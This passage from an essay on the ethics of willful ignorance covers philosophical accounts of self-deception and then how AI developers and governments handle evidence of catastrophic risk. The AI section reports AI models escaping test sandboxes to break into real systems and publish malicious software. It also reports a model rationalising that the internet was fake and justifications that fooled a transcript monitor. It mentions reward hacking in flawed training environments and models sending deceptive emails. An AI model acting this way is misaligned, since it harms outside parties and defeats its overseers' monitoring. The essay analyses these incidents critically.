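One way to judge a motive is to ask whether the person would have done the same thing with full knowledge. Paul would have, but Leila wouldn't. But suppose Patty would have driven the crate even if her son had told her about the drugs. She would fail this test, although she acted only to save the relationship. The test can also be too lenient. Grossman and van der Weele's model suggests that some people avoid information because it would move them to give up money. A manager who avoids the gauge for that reason would have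 shut the tank down if she had known. She therefore passes the test, although her ignorance is what lets her keep the money.

Wieland prefers to ask whether the person would still have done wrong if doing right had been easier. Patty would have refused to carry the crate if she and her son had been on good terms. If Paul would avoid the gauge for a $100 bonus, while another manager would do so only to save 300 jobs, Paul's motive is worse because he would do wrong in many more situations. A willfully ignorant person and a knowing one are equally culpable if they would do wrong across the same range of easier situations.

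Sarch objects that such tests blame people for their character, since what someone would have done in other circumstances didn't cause what she actually did. Wieland answers that we can judge how bad her actual motive was from what she would have done. This answer is reasonable, and an investigator can sometimes observe the easier situation. If a regulator offered to cover the full cost of a shutdown and the company still refused to read the gauge, cost was probably not its main reason for refusing.

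### Whether self-deceivers can help it

Paul and Leila know that they are avoiding the gauge, but a self-deceived manager may sincerely believe that her tank is safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Neil Levy's argument that people should stop presuming that self-deceivers are responsible for deceiving themselves. A person can guard against a bias only if she has some sign that she might be biased, and a strong enough bias can remove every doubt that would have warned her. Levy therefore regards self-deception as a kind of mistake.

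Whether this excuses her depends partly on a more general dispute that Wieland (2020) describes in *Ethics of ignorance*. Volitionists hold that people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they ought to inform themselves better. Attributionists hold that people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Levy's argument is strong if the volitionists are right. If the attributionists are right, a manager who deceives herself because she cares too little about the town is culpable even if she never noticed her bias. But attributionism doesn't imply that all self-deceivers are culpable, because parents who can't believe that their son is a traitor may be biased by love rather than by a lack of moral concern.

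Nelkin (2012) argues in *Responsibility and Self-Deception* that people can be culpable for self-deception they didn't intend. In Nelkin's account, self-deceivers are motivated by a desire to believe something, which is different from wanting it to be true. A manager who wants her tank to be safe might still read the gauge carefully, but wanting to believe it is safe gives her a reason to avoid the gauge. If she was able to recognize and act on the reasons against indulging that desire, she can be responsible for deceiving herself even if she didn't plan to.

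Galeotti, in *The Attribution of Responsibility to Self-Deceivers*, agrees that the lack of direct control is a problem, but thinks it crucial to settle who is responsible when self-deception occurs in politics. Her example is a government that deceives itself into believing the country faces an imminent nuclear threat. The importance of such cases doesn't show that the government had any control. She also accepts that even if self-deception is intentional, people may be less blameworthy because they are under pressure and only partly aware of what they are doing.

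A better reply to Levy is that many self-deceivers did have doubts at first. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who knows that his ship is in bad repair, stifles his doubts and sends it to sea full of passengers. By the time it sails he sincerely believes it is safe, but he is responsible for what he did while he still doubted. Clifford added that the owner would be just as guilty if the ship arrived safely. Levy's argument is more convincing about people who never had doubts.

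Failing to notice a bias is a weaker excuse for an institution than for an individual. A manager may get no warning of her own bias, but a company employs people who don't share it and can ask them in advance to check her conclusions. If the directors never arranged this, they can't excuse the company on the grounds that nobody noticed the bias.

### Ignorance that no member chose

The three engineers who each found a different sign of a flawed tank design put the chance of a flaw at only 21 percent, though the three signs together supported 87 percent. None of them avoided the truth, so it isn't obvious that anyone is to blame for the company's ignorance. In a pandemic, a government might similarly excuse itself by saying it didn't know how infectious a new variant was. Brown, in *Group excuse from blameless ignorance*, assumes that groups can be morally responsible and argues that ignorance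 can plausibly excuse them as it excuses individuals.

Schwenkenbecher's *How We Fail to Know* (2022) builds on Gideon Rosen's view that ignorance is blameworthy only if someone earlier failed in a duty to find out, such as a duty to ask questions or stop to think. Schwenkenbecher adds that these duties can concern what other people know. Suppose it takes two passers-by to rescue a drowning child. One of them can't excuse herself by saying she thought the other hadn't noticed the child, because she should have told him. When nobody can obtain the knowledge alone, the group may hold the duty jointly, and each member then has a duty to contribute.

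On this view, each engineer should have mentioned what she found. Even if just two had shared their findings, they would have put the chance of a flaw at about 57 percent, high enough to justify asking the third.

Telling people the facts isn't always enough, because they may also need to know what others think. Schwenkenbecher cites a study by Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim in which students who had no doubts about climate change were less willing to discuss it when they wrongly thought their fellow students disagreed with them. Correcting this mistake made concerned students more willing to talk. Someone who keeps quiet about a danger can therefore help keep others quiet, even if everyone already knows the facts.

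Schwenkenbecher largely leaves open who is to blame when a group fails in such a duty, but the engineers' case suggests some answers. If a manager kept the engineers apart so that they wouldn't compare notes, she is to blame. Sarch would also treat the company as knowing about the flaw, since its employee culpably kept her colleagues ignorant. If nobody separated them but the company had no procedure for comparing such signs, whoever was responsible for creating one is mainly to blame. If the company had a sensible procedure and still missed the flaw, perhaps nobody is to blame.

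Rival companies or states may have no such person. The philosopher Virginia Held argued that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to organize itself into a group that can decide what to do. By that standard, ten states with dangerous laboratories could share the blame for never creating a body to compare their accident records. Schwenkenbecher claims only that if groups can have moral duties at all, they can have duties to know. Someone who doubts that groups have minds could accept most of this by treating these duties as ones that individuals have toward one another.

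Blame is harder to assign when ignorance benefits nearly everyone in a group. Rosen thinks ancient slaveholders may have been blamelessly ignorant that slavery was wrong. Michele Moody-Adams, whose view Wieland (2017) discusses, thinks they could and should have known better but did not want to. *Knowing Better* (2024) argues that much of the ignorance that protects a dominant group isn't willful, even though its members benefit from it.

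### Victims who cannot object

In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2006) applies a similar worry to climate change, where people living now get the benefits of cheap energy and later generations suffer most of the harm. Part of the argument concerns generations that never meet. Suppose each generation gains 10 by polluting but makes the next one lose 30. If they all pollute, the first gains 10 and every later generation ends up with −20. If none pollutes, they all get 0, which every generation except the first would prefer. But when a generation's turn comes, it can't undo what the previous one did, and it still gains 10 by polluting.

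Countries with a similar problem can punish one another or trade favors, but people who are not yet born can do neither. (Real generations overlap, which Gardiner thinks complicates the problem without solving it.)

Gardiner argues that this situation tempts people to corrupt their own moral reasoning. Climate change raises many real difficulties, so they can dwell on scientific uncertainty or other countries' emissions and pay little attention to what they owe their descendants. They can also sign weak treaties and celebrate them as achievements. This lets them exploit the future "without the unpleasantness of admitting it". Gardiner suggests that scholars may be affected too. They usually model climate change as a conflict between countries that each represent their citizens forever, and so assume that generations have no conflict with each other.

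This differs from Bénabou's model, in which people deny bad news partly because they dread a loss they will share. People who will die before the worst effects arrive have less to dread for themselves. They are more likely to stay ignorant so they can think well of themselves, as in the experiments where players chose not to learn what their choices did to someone else. Most of the people they harm aren't born yet, so they can't challenge them.

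Gardiner shows that people have a motive and an opportunity to deceive themselves, but not that they have done so. Scholars may prefer the model of rival countries because it explains why treaties fail. In *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, a reply to critics, Gardiner (2014) stresses that the theory combines several obstacles to ethical action, so corruption need not explain every failure to act.

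When victims can't object, those who benefit have a stronger duty to investigate, because the victims can't do it for them, so failing to investigate is more blameworthy. But those who benefit also hear fewer complaints that might make them doubt themselves, and on Levy's view a person who never came to doubt is harder to blame.

### When it is permissible not to know

Nobody can investigate everything. *The Obligation to Know* argues that people can't reasonably be expected to respond to every call for help, but can't defensibly refuse to listen to any of them. They have a limited duty to learn about the harm they contribute to. Schwenkenbecher similarly points out that looking for a better solution takes time that could be spent using an adequate one.

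The solvent company illustrates how such a limit might work. Its test costs $5 million, and changing a harmful formula would prevent $500 million of harm for $100 million, a net saving of $400 million. At a 20 percent chance that the solvent is harmful, the test is worth $80 million on average, so the company ought to run it. At 1 percent, the test is worth only $4 million, and the company may reasonably spend the money elsewhere. Ignorance came out ahead at 20 percent in the earlier calculation because only the company's losses were counted. If the harm were a thousand times greater, the test would be worth running even at a chance of about 1 in 100,000.

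Some knowledge is also dangerous to obtain. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones, and its other molecules would be reversed too, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop it. Nobody could yet make one in December 2024, when 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* against doing so unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave up the project.

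These scientists chose not to learn how to make a mirror bacterium or how a living one would behave, but they studied the danger by safer means and published a technical report of about 300 pages on it. That is very different from a company cancelling a safety test because the result might be "dangerous knowledge" while it keeps selling the product.

Whether chosen ignorance is permissible depends on what people do while they remain ignorant. It is permissible if they give up the dangerous activity or take the precautions that a bad answer would require. If they carry on without those precautions, they are evading the truth unless two conditions hold. Investigating must involve greater losses than it could be expected to prevent, counting everyone's losses, and they must be willing to tell the people at risk what they suspect and why they aren't investigating.

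| Who remains ignorant | What they do meanwhile | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists who refuse to make mirror bacteria | They give up the activity and publish the danger | Permissible |
| The solvent company, at a 1 percent chance of harm | It keeps selling, but tells users about its suspicion | Permissible |
| Paul, who wants his bonus | He keeps the tank in service and tells nobody | Evasion |
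| Leila, who dreads the answer | She keeps the tank in service and tells nobody | Evasion |

Paul and Leila get the same result because their operators are in the same danger, although Leila deserves less blame. Nobody can warn people who are not yet born, so the nearest substitute is to publish the suspicion where others can object on their behalf.

The test is most demanding when investigating is dangerous and the existing activity may be too. Suppose a laboratory stores a virus that might be one mutation away from spreading through the air. Its scientists refuse to find out because the experiment could create an airborne strain. They are right to refuse, but they should store the virus as securely as if it were already airborne.

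## How AI developers handle evidence of catastrophic risk

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do most of the testing that could show whether those models are dangerous. They also decide how long to test, who sees the results and whether to release a model despite signs of danger. The solvent company had the same powers and similar reasons to misuse them. But some AI researchers now say publicly that the technology their employers are building might kill everyone, which the solvent company's scientists never said about their product.

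*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four practices that can keep people from understanding a risk. A company can influence what research is done, control who sees the results, affect how much people trust them, or avoid acknowledging the risk. A developer may have an innocent reason for any of these, so judging its conduct requires knowing what it suspected, what it could have found out, and whether and why it avoided finding out.

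### Choosing what to study

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) reviewed the published safety research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It identified three subjects on which the companies had published little or nothing and had little incentive to do more. These included the risks from AI systems interacting with each other and the deliberate creation of misbehaving models to study them. Anthropic has since created such models on a large scale, so a weak incentive to investigate a subject is poor evidence that a company won't investigate it.

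*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that profit may keep corporate labs from studying or publicizing the harms of products already in use, while the labs focus on theoretical risks and malicious users. If so, commercial pressure distorts research on everyday harms more than research on catastrophes.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. One person who had tested the older GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the work faster.

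In early 2026, Anthropic was testing whether its models could break into computer systems, often in environments that outside firms had built. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that a company-wide security effort that spring overlooked these evaluations, and that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterward. The company had held evidence since April of three cases in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems, but it did not find them until it searched the transcripts in July, which took a day.

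### Controlling who sees the results

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its safety report in August. Google said it had tested its model before release, and an adviser to xAI said the same of Grok 4. If so, both companies had safety findings that people using the models couldn't see until the reports came out.

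The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. The researchers described this as a way to protect the company's competitive position. Such a rule can hold back a safety finding even if nobody intended it to.

Developers have made some promises to tell governments about dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) compared these promises as of that July. Anthropic said it "will notify" the US government if a model needed more than its standard protections. Google DeepMind said only that it "aims to share information" if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed a material risk that the company had not mitigated. This wording lets the company avoid sharing information by concluding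 that its safeguards are good enough.

In September 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to approved partners without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The timing looks bad because the institute had reported a month earlier that models it was testing had created fake identities and sent deceptive emails (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). But comparable American organizations did get access to the new model, and British officials suspected that Anthropic was aligning itself with the Trump administration. They feared that Washington would become the only place where anyone reviewed such models, according to Semafor's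 *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision.

### Deciding how far to trust a warning

AI models learn many of their skills by attempting tasks in training environments that score the results. If an environment is flawed, a model can earn a high score by cheating, and Anthropic has found that cheating in training can lead to worse behavior elsewhere. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged many of the flawed ones, but Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer. In April the company froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of its environments for repair.

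A company can also make a danger seem less serious by choosing milder words. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If this is true, they are hiding how worried they are, though not that the risk exists.

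| Conduct | What did the developer suspect? | What could it have found out? | Did it avoid finding out? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortened its tests | That new models might be dangerous | Capabilities that take months to discover | It left less time to look | Probably to release sooner |
| xAI delayed its report on Grok 4 | Unknown | It had reportedly run the tests | No, but others had to wait | Unknown |
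| Anthropic checked only a sample of transcripts | Nothing specific, on the published record | That models had broken into real systems | It didn't look | Its attention was elsewhere |
| Anthropic's reviewers dismissed flags | That an environment might be flawed | Whether it was, by checking further | They explained some flags away | Unknown, but they had too much to review |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK testers | Unknown | Anything the UK testers would have noticed | Only in part, since US organizations had access | Unexplained |

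None of these cases meets Lynch's conditions for willful ignorance, because there is no evidence that anyone avoided a test for fear of the answer. OpenAI's shorter tests may have had the same effect, but wanting to release a product sooner is different from wanting not to know whether it is dangerous. However, the messages about Meta's lawyers became public only because of a lawsuit, so similar messages about catastrophic risk could exist without being public.

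### Risks that belong to nobody

A company can fail to acknowledge a risk without anyone denying it. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build AI agents, systems that use tools and take many steps toward a goal with little supervision. Each developer ranked five risks they considered relevant to their own product and explained the ranking.

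Most of the developers' reasons concerned the product's success. Fourteen mentioned how well the agent did its job, 13 whether people would want to use it, and 12 how serious a failure would be after launch. They didn't treat job losses or the wider loss of privacy as central concerns. Twenty-two said that safeguards added to engineering costs, and 15 said that some risks were largely another team's responsibility. One developer said that regulatory matters were "not really my concern".

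This resembles the briefing on the American nuclear war plan, where the number of deaths was outside the briefer's subject. Lee and colleagues claim only that the developers' work gave them few occasions to raise the wider harms, not that the developers were unaware of them. The developers also tended to give a risk higher priority when they didn't know how to fix it, which is the opposite of what one would expect from people trying not to know.

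The study provides little direct evidence about catastrophic risk because the developers were building products for uses such as customer support, not training frontier models. They all worked for one company and had already tried to reduce risks in their products, so they were probably more alert to risk than most developers. If even they had trouble accounting for wider harms, teams without that experience would probably do worse.

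### Break-ins during safety tests

The best evidence that a developer has looked for bad news about its own models is Anthropic's review of its test runs in July 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own test runs. By July 24 it had found three incidents, which it published on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organizations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

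In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave it access. In August, while preparing transcripts for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

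| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | It repeatedly concluded that the internet was simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
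| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It took everything for a replica, then realized its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not studied this case in depth by September |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. It thought the models had arguably been reasonable in believing they were in a simulation. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what its models believed from what they had written.

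On August 4, OpenAI reported that its models had also broken into a real website during a test by Irregular, the firm that had built the environments in Anthropic's incidents. Once one company has admitted to a break-in, the next admission is probably easier, so candor may spread among rivals as denial does in Bénabou's model. But Anthropic started looking only after a rival's disclosure, which suggests that its ordinary checks might not have found the evidence until much later.

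### Why the models discounted the evidence

Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number so that it could open an email account and publish its package. When that failed, it found a free email service that worked. Early on, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

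Anthropic could investigate this by returning to a particular moment and rerunning it with different evidence, which nobody could do with a plant manager. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the same evidence to separate copies of the model, without the preceding task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

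The separate copies resemble the observers in Galeotti's test for self-deception, who see the same evidence but don't share the wish. Anthropic calls the pattern "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. But in their experiments, the model's interpretation of the evidence depended on the task, whether or not it had beliefs or wishes in the human sense.

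The model's justifications also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic tested for reviewing transcripts for dangerous behavior. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, but about half when researchers removed that reasoning and left only what the model had done and seen. Human supervisors could make the same mistake if they judged a decision mainly by a subordinate's explanation of it.

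Anthropic's decisions also contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that rewarded the model for giving up on an impossible task instead of cheating, and one without. The company had weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy and very little evidence that they helped. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it.

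Anthropic now calls this a mistake. Later experiments suggested that the exercises reduced biased reasoning and were not a major cause of laziness. The company had a motive to prefer the more usable model, and it accepted weak evidence that favored that choice. This could be the kind of bias Mele describes, but someone weighing the same evidence impartially might have chosen the same version. Anthropic also ran the later experiments and published results that made it look bad, which is some evidence against the idea that it was protecting a comfortable belief.

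The September assessment also reports that Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe. In simulations of the same kind of task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. Anthropic cautions that these rates may be inflated because the test was designed to provoke bad behavior. It has given METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, access to the transcripts and permission to question Anthropic employees about confidential matters. METR's review will be a better check than the company's own account, since Anthropic decided what that account would cover.

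### What Anthropic's researchers say

In a resignation post, Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He also wrote, as quoted by Axios, that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one.

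Hubinger was talking about future systems. He called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). In his earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he also described most current models as "pretty well aligned" but explained why he was still very worried about later ones.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, posted a longer explanation in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Marks, developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing less responsible companies. Marks added that existing methods can nudge AI systems toward better behavior but can't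 robustly align them, and that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their successors.

NASA's managers were far less worried about losing a shuttle than its engineers were. If Marks is right, AI developers have the opposite problem, with leaders who are the most worried and do hear the warnings. The plan to have AI align its successors may be impossible to test at full scale beforehand, like the plans Clarke called fantasy documents, but Marks and Hubinger openly admit how weak it is.

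Other employees have expressed similar fears. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Alex Turner had left Google DeepMind in June over concerns like Coxon's, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement about safety at these companies since 2023.

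These statements are good evidence of what their authors think, but weaker evidence of what their colleagues think. Neither Hubinger nor Marks cited a survey, and people who sign letters may be more worried than those who don't. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in a passage quoted by TechSpot that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them but were determined to get there first.

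### Four readings of why developers continue

| Reading | What the leaders privately believe | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-deception under competition | The danger is small, or their own work reduces it, despite contrary evidence | Records of that evidence being explained away |
| Open-eyed risk-taking | The danger is serious, but the rewards are worth it | High private estimates that rarely change a decision |
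| Taking part lowers the risk | The danger is serious, and would be worse without them | Costly choices that make sense only as a way of reducing the danger |
| Exaggeration | The danger is much smaller than they say | Private estimates below the public ones |

The charge of exaggeration comes from AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates automated decision-making. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, by its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), contrasts AI companies with cigarette manufacturers, who responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about speculative future dangers to distract politicians from present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes. As evidence, he points out that some executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and then didn't observe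 it. Later that year, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised its voluntary rules.

This shows that talk of extinction may have been useful to the companies, but it doesn't show that they disbelieved it. Someone who sincerely wants everyone to stop may still refuse to stop alone. Kayser-Bril offers no private record of executives who thought the danger was small, and Coxon says executives sound more frightened in private than in public. The researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators that fears of human extinction from AI go back decades, to before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. In the testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he accepted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but thought they were mainly frightened of what they were about to build.

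A company can use even a sincere fear selectively. It might talk about extinction when regulators ask about present harms, then describe its models as safe when customers ask. Security experts quoted in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought the break-ins called for tighter oversight, not panic. Companies could follow that advice whether or not the larger fears are justified.

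Marks's explanation combines knowingly taking a risk with believing that taking part lowers it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar predicament, in which developers increasingly agree that they may need to slow down but think none can realistically do so alone. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a safety commitment that had applied regardless of what its rivals did. That could be a reasonable response to competition or a sign that competition had weakened its standards.

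Some people clearly think that taking part lowers the risk. In September 2026, the researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he said this while announcing that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce the danger. But a good reason for joining a safety team may not justify training a more powerful model.

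If these researchers are right about their colleagues, the developers recognize the danger but could still be deceiving themselves about their own part in it. Suppose each of five companies continues because it believes it is the most responsible. At least four are wrong, although each may be able to defend its own case. The bias might be visible only when all the companies' answers are compared, as with the students who rated themselves in the top one percent for getting along with others. This belief is also convenient, because it lets a company pursue profit and a good cause by doing the same thing.

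An investigator would need to know what evidence would convince a company that its participation makes the world more dangerous. For instance, its entry into the race might have led rivals to move faster, or its research might have helped them. If the company has studied these effects and published the results, its belief to the contrary deserves some credit. Leaders who refused to allow such a study because the results might oblige them to stop would be engaging in strategic non-investigation.

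### The motives of those who warn

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, has said that he came across the arguments about catastrophic risk from AI years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but paid them little attention because he wanted to feel good about his work. Worry about the future of his children and grandson helped change his mind.

Bengio's account is closer to Grossman and van der Weele's explanation, that people avoid knowledge to protect their self-image, than to a fear of lawsuits. He was a university professor, and his motive didn't depend on a contract or a product launch. People can misremember their past motives, especially after changing their minds, but he had little to gain by admitting that he had looked away.

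People who warn about AI can also have motives, since a warning can bring attention, donations or a reputation for courage. Bengio now leads a nonprofit that develops safer AI, so his current work depends on people taking the danger seriously. Critics quoted by Axios suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. This financial explanation doesn't fit Coxon well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. His post had more than 115 million views, so he may have gained in other ways, but there is no evidence that he resigned to become famous.

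Hubinger and Marks, who have stayed with their employer, risk embarrassing it by speaking out, which makes their statements more credible. But they also have a reason to think that their safety work justifies staying. As with the developers, a motive on either side is a reason to examine the evidence more carefully, but it doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

### Looking, publishing and continuing

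Suppose a developer tests its models thoroughly, publishes everything it learns and admits that the models might lead to human extinction, but keeps building more powerful ones. It could still be reckless, even though it isn't lying, concealing the danger or choosing to be ignorant. A 10 percent chance of extinction is a substantial risk, so whether the developer is reckless depends on whether it is justified in adding to the effort that causes that risk.

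If the chance of extinction were 10 percent if one careful company stopped and 9 percent if it continued, continuing would save about 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. If the company's participation made its rivals hurry and the chance were 11 percent, continuing would cause about 80 million more deaths. Nobody can measure such a small difference in the chance of an unprecedented event, and a company that earns billions by continuing is badly placed to judge which figure is right.

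AI developers need to disclose the danger, but disclosure can't justify the risk by itself. People who learn that a nearby chemical plant may explode can at least consider moving, but no one can move away from a danger to the whole species, and telling people about it doesn't mean they have agreed to it. Disclosure does let them demand that someone stop the company. A developer that sincerely wants to reduce the risk should welcome rules that bind it as well as its rivals, and looking at its lobbying would be a good way to check whether it does.

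Anthropic disclosed the July incidents and reports that it responded by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly pausing its own, and suspending its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor to block escapes. By August 31 most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk environments remained paused. The company also called on the industry to adopt, as soon as possible, a shared and verifiable way of pacing AI development.

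These pauses show that a developer can stop part of its work without waiting for its rivals. But they were mostly short, and they followed incidents that had already embarrassed the company. A developer that continues its work only to reduce the danger should be willing to stop for longer if it finds that the work is adding to the danger, even if a rival then overtakes it.

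## What governments choose not to find out

A government can control what almost everyone learns about a risk. It funds research that no customer would buy, runs the satellites and statistical offices, and can classify, delay or end an inquiry. It can also commission studies that nobody else could afford and order companies to hand over their data. A company that cancels a study has less control, because a university may still run the test.

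Governments seldom have to pay damages for failing to study a danger, but a finding can oblige them to spend money or give up a policy. Suppose a £5 million study has a 20 percent chance of showing that a country needs new defenses, which would cost £1 billion now and prevent £10 billion of damage in fifteen years. The study is worth 0.2 × (10 − 1) = £1.8 billion to the country. A minister who expects to leave office in four years, and cares only about the budget until then, sees only a 20 percent chance of a £1 billion bill. If the study already exists, she has a similar reason to delay publishing it.

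### Voting against a panel on nuclear war

In October 2024, Ireland and New Zealand proposed an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. It would study the physical and social consequences from local to planetary scale, over days to decades. According to the United Nations record, 144 states voted for the proposal in committee, 30 abstained, and France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. The full Assembly approved the panel on December 24 by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions, according to the voting record for the UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024). The panel's 21 experts are due to present their findings in 2027.

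Britain's Foreign Office argued that the "devastating consequences" of nuclear war were already well known, The Guardian reported in *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*. The general conclusion was well known, but the details were not. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that the UN had not carried out such a study since the 1980s. American war planners had left fire damage out of their calculations for decades while scientists disagreed about whether anyone could predict it. In 2025, a US National Academies study requested by Congress found large gaps in what scientists know about the smoke from burning cities and its effects on climate and food.

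The stated reason also doesn't explain why Britain voted no. A government that only thinks a study is redundant can abstain, as the United States did. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* says that France and the United Kingdom reportedly tried to get other NATO members to vote against the panel too. If so, they probably thought it would do harm. They may have feared that its findings would help campaigns to ban nuclear weapons, or that its sponsors' support for disarmament would bias the panel. Only the second fear concerns the quality of the evidence, and they could have addressed it by pressing for a say in who sat on the panel.

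China supported the panel, so having nuclear weapons did not determine how a state voted. Britain may have its own secret studies. Its vote is therefore better evidence that it didn't want an authoritative public answer than that it wanted to remain ignorant itself.

### Ending the American climate assessment

The three governments that opposed the nuclear panel couldn't stop it, but the US government had much more control over its own climate research. A 1990 law requires a national assessment of climate change at least every four years, and the fifth appeared in November 2023. In April 2025, the Trump administration dismissed all of the nearly 400 volunteer authors working on the sixth. It told them by email that it was reevaluating the assessment's scope under the 1990 law, and that there might be opportunities to contribute later.

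In May, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced that it would stop updating its database of weather and climate disasters that each cost the country at least $1 billion. The database listed 403 disasters between 1980 and 2024, which together cost more than $2.9 trillion. NOAA attributed the decision to changing priorities, its legal mandates and staffing.

A new administration that reasonably wants to change a report's scope doesn't have to dismiss every author before deciding what the new scope will be. The authors were unpaid, so dismissing them saved little by itself. That year the Energy Department also commissioned a climate report from five scientists known for doubting mainstream views, who concluded that people had exaggerated some of the dangers. So the administration was still willing to pay for climate research, at least by authors whose views it liked.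 Choosing authors this way biases the evidence, although officials who sincerely thought the earlier assessments alarmist might have seen it as a correction.

Staffing is a more plausible reason for ending the disaster database, because NOAA had lost many employees, though the administration had chosen to make those cuts. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. had also made a scientific case against the database, arguing that its methods were opaque and that rising losses partly reflected the growing amount of property exposed to disasters. NOAA could have answered both complaints by publishing more of its data and adjusting for that growth instead of ending the series.

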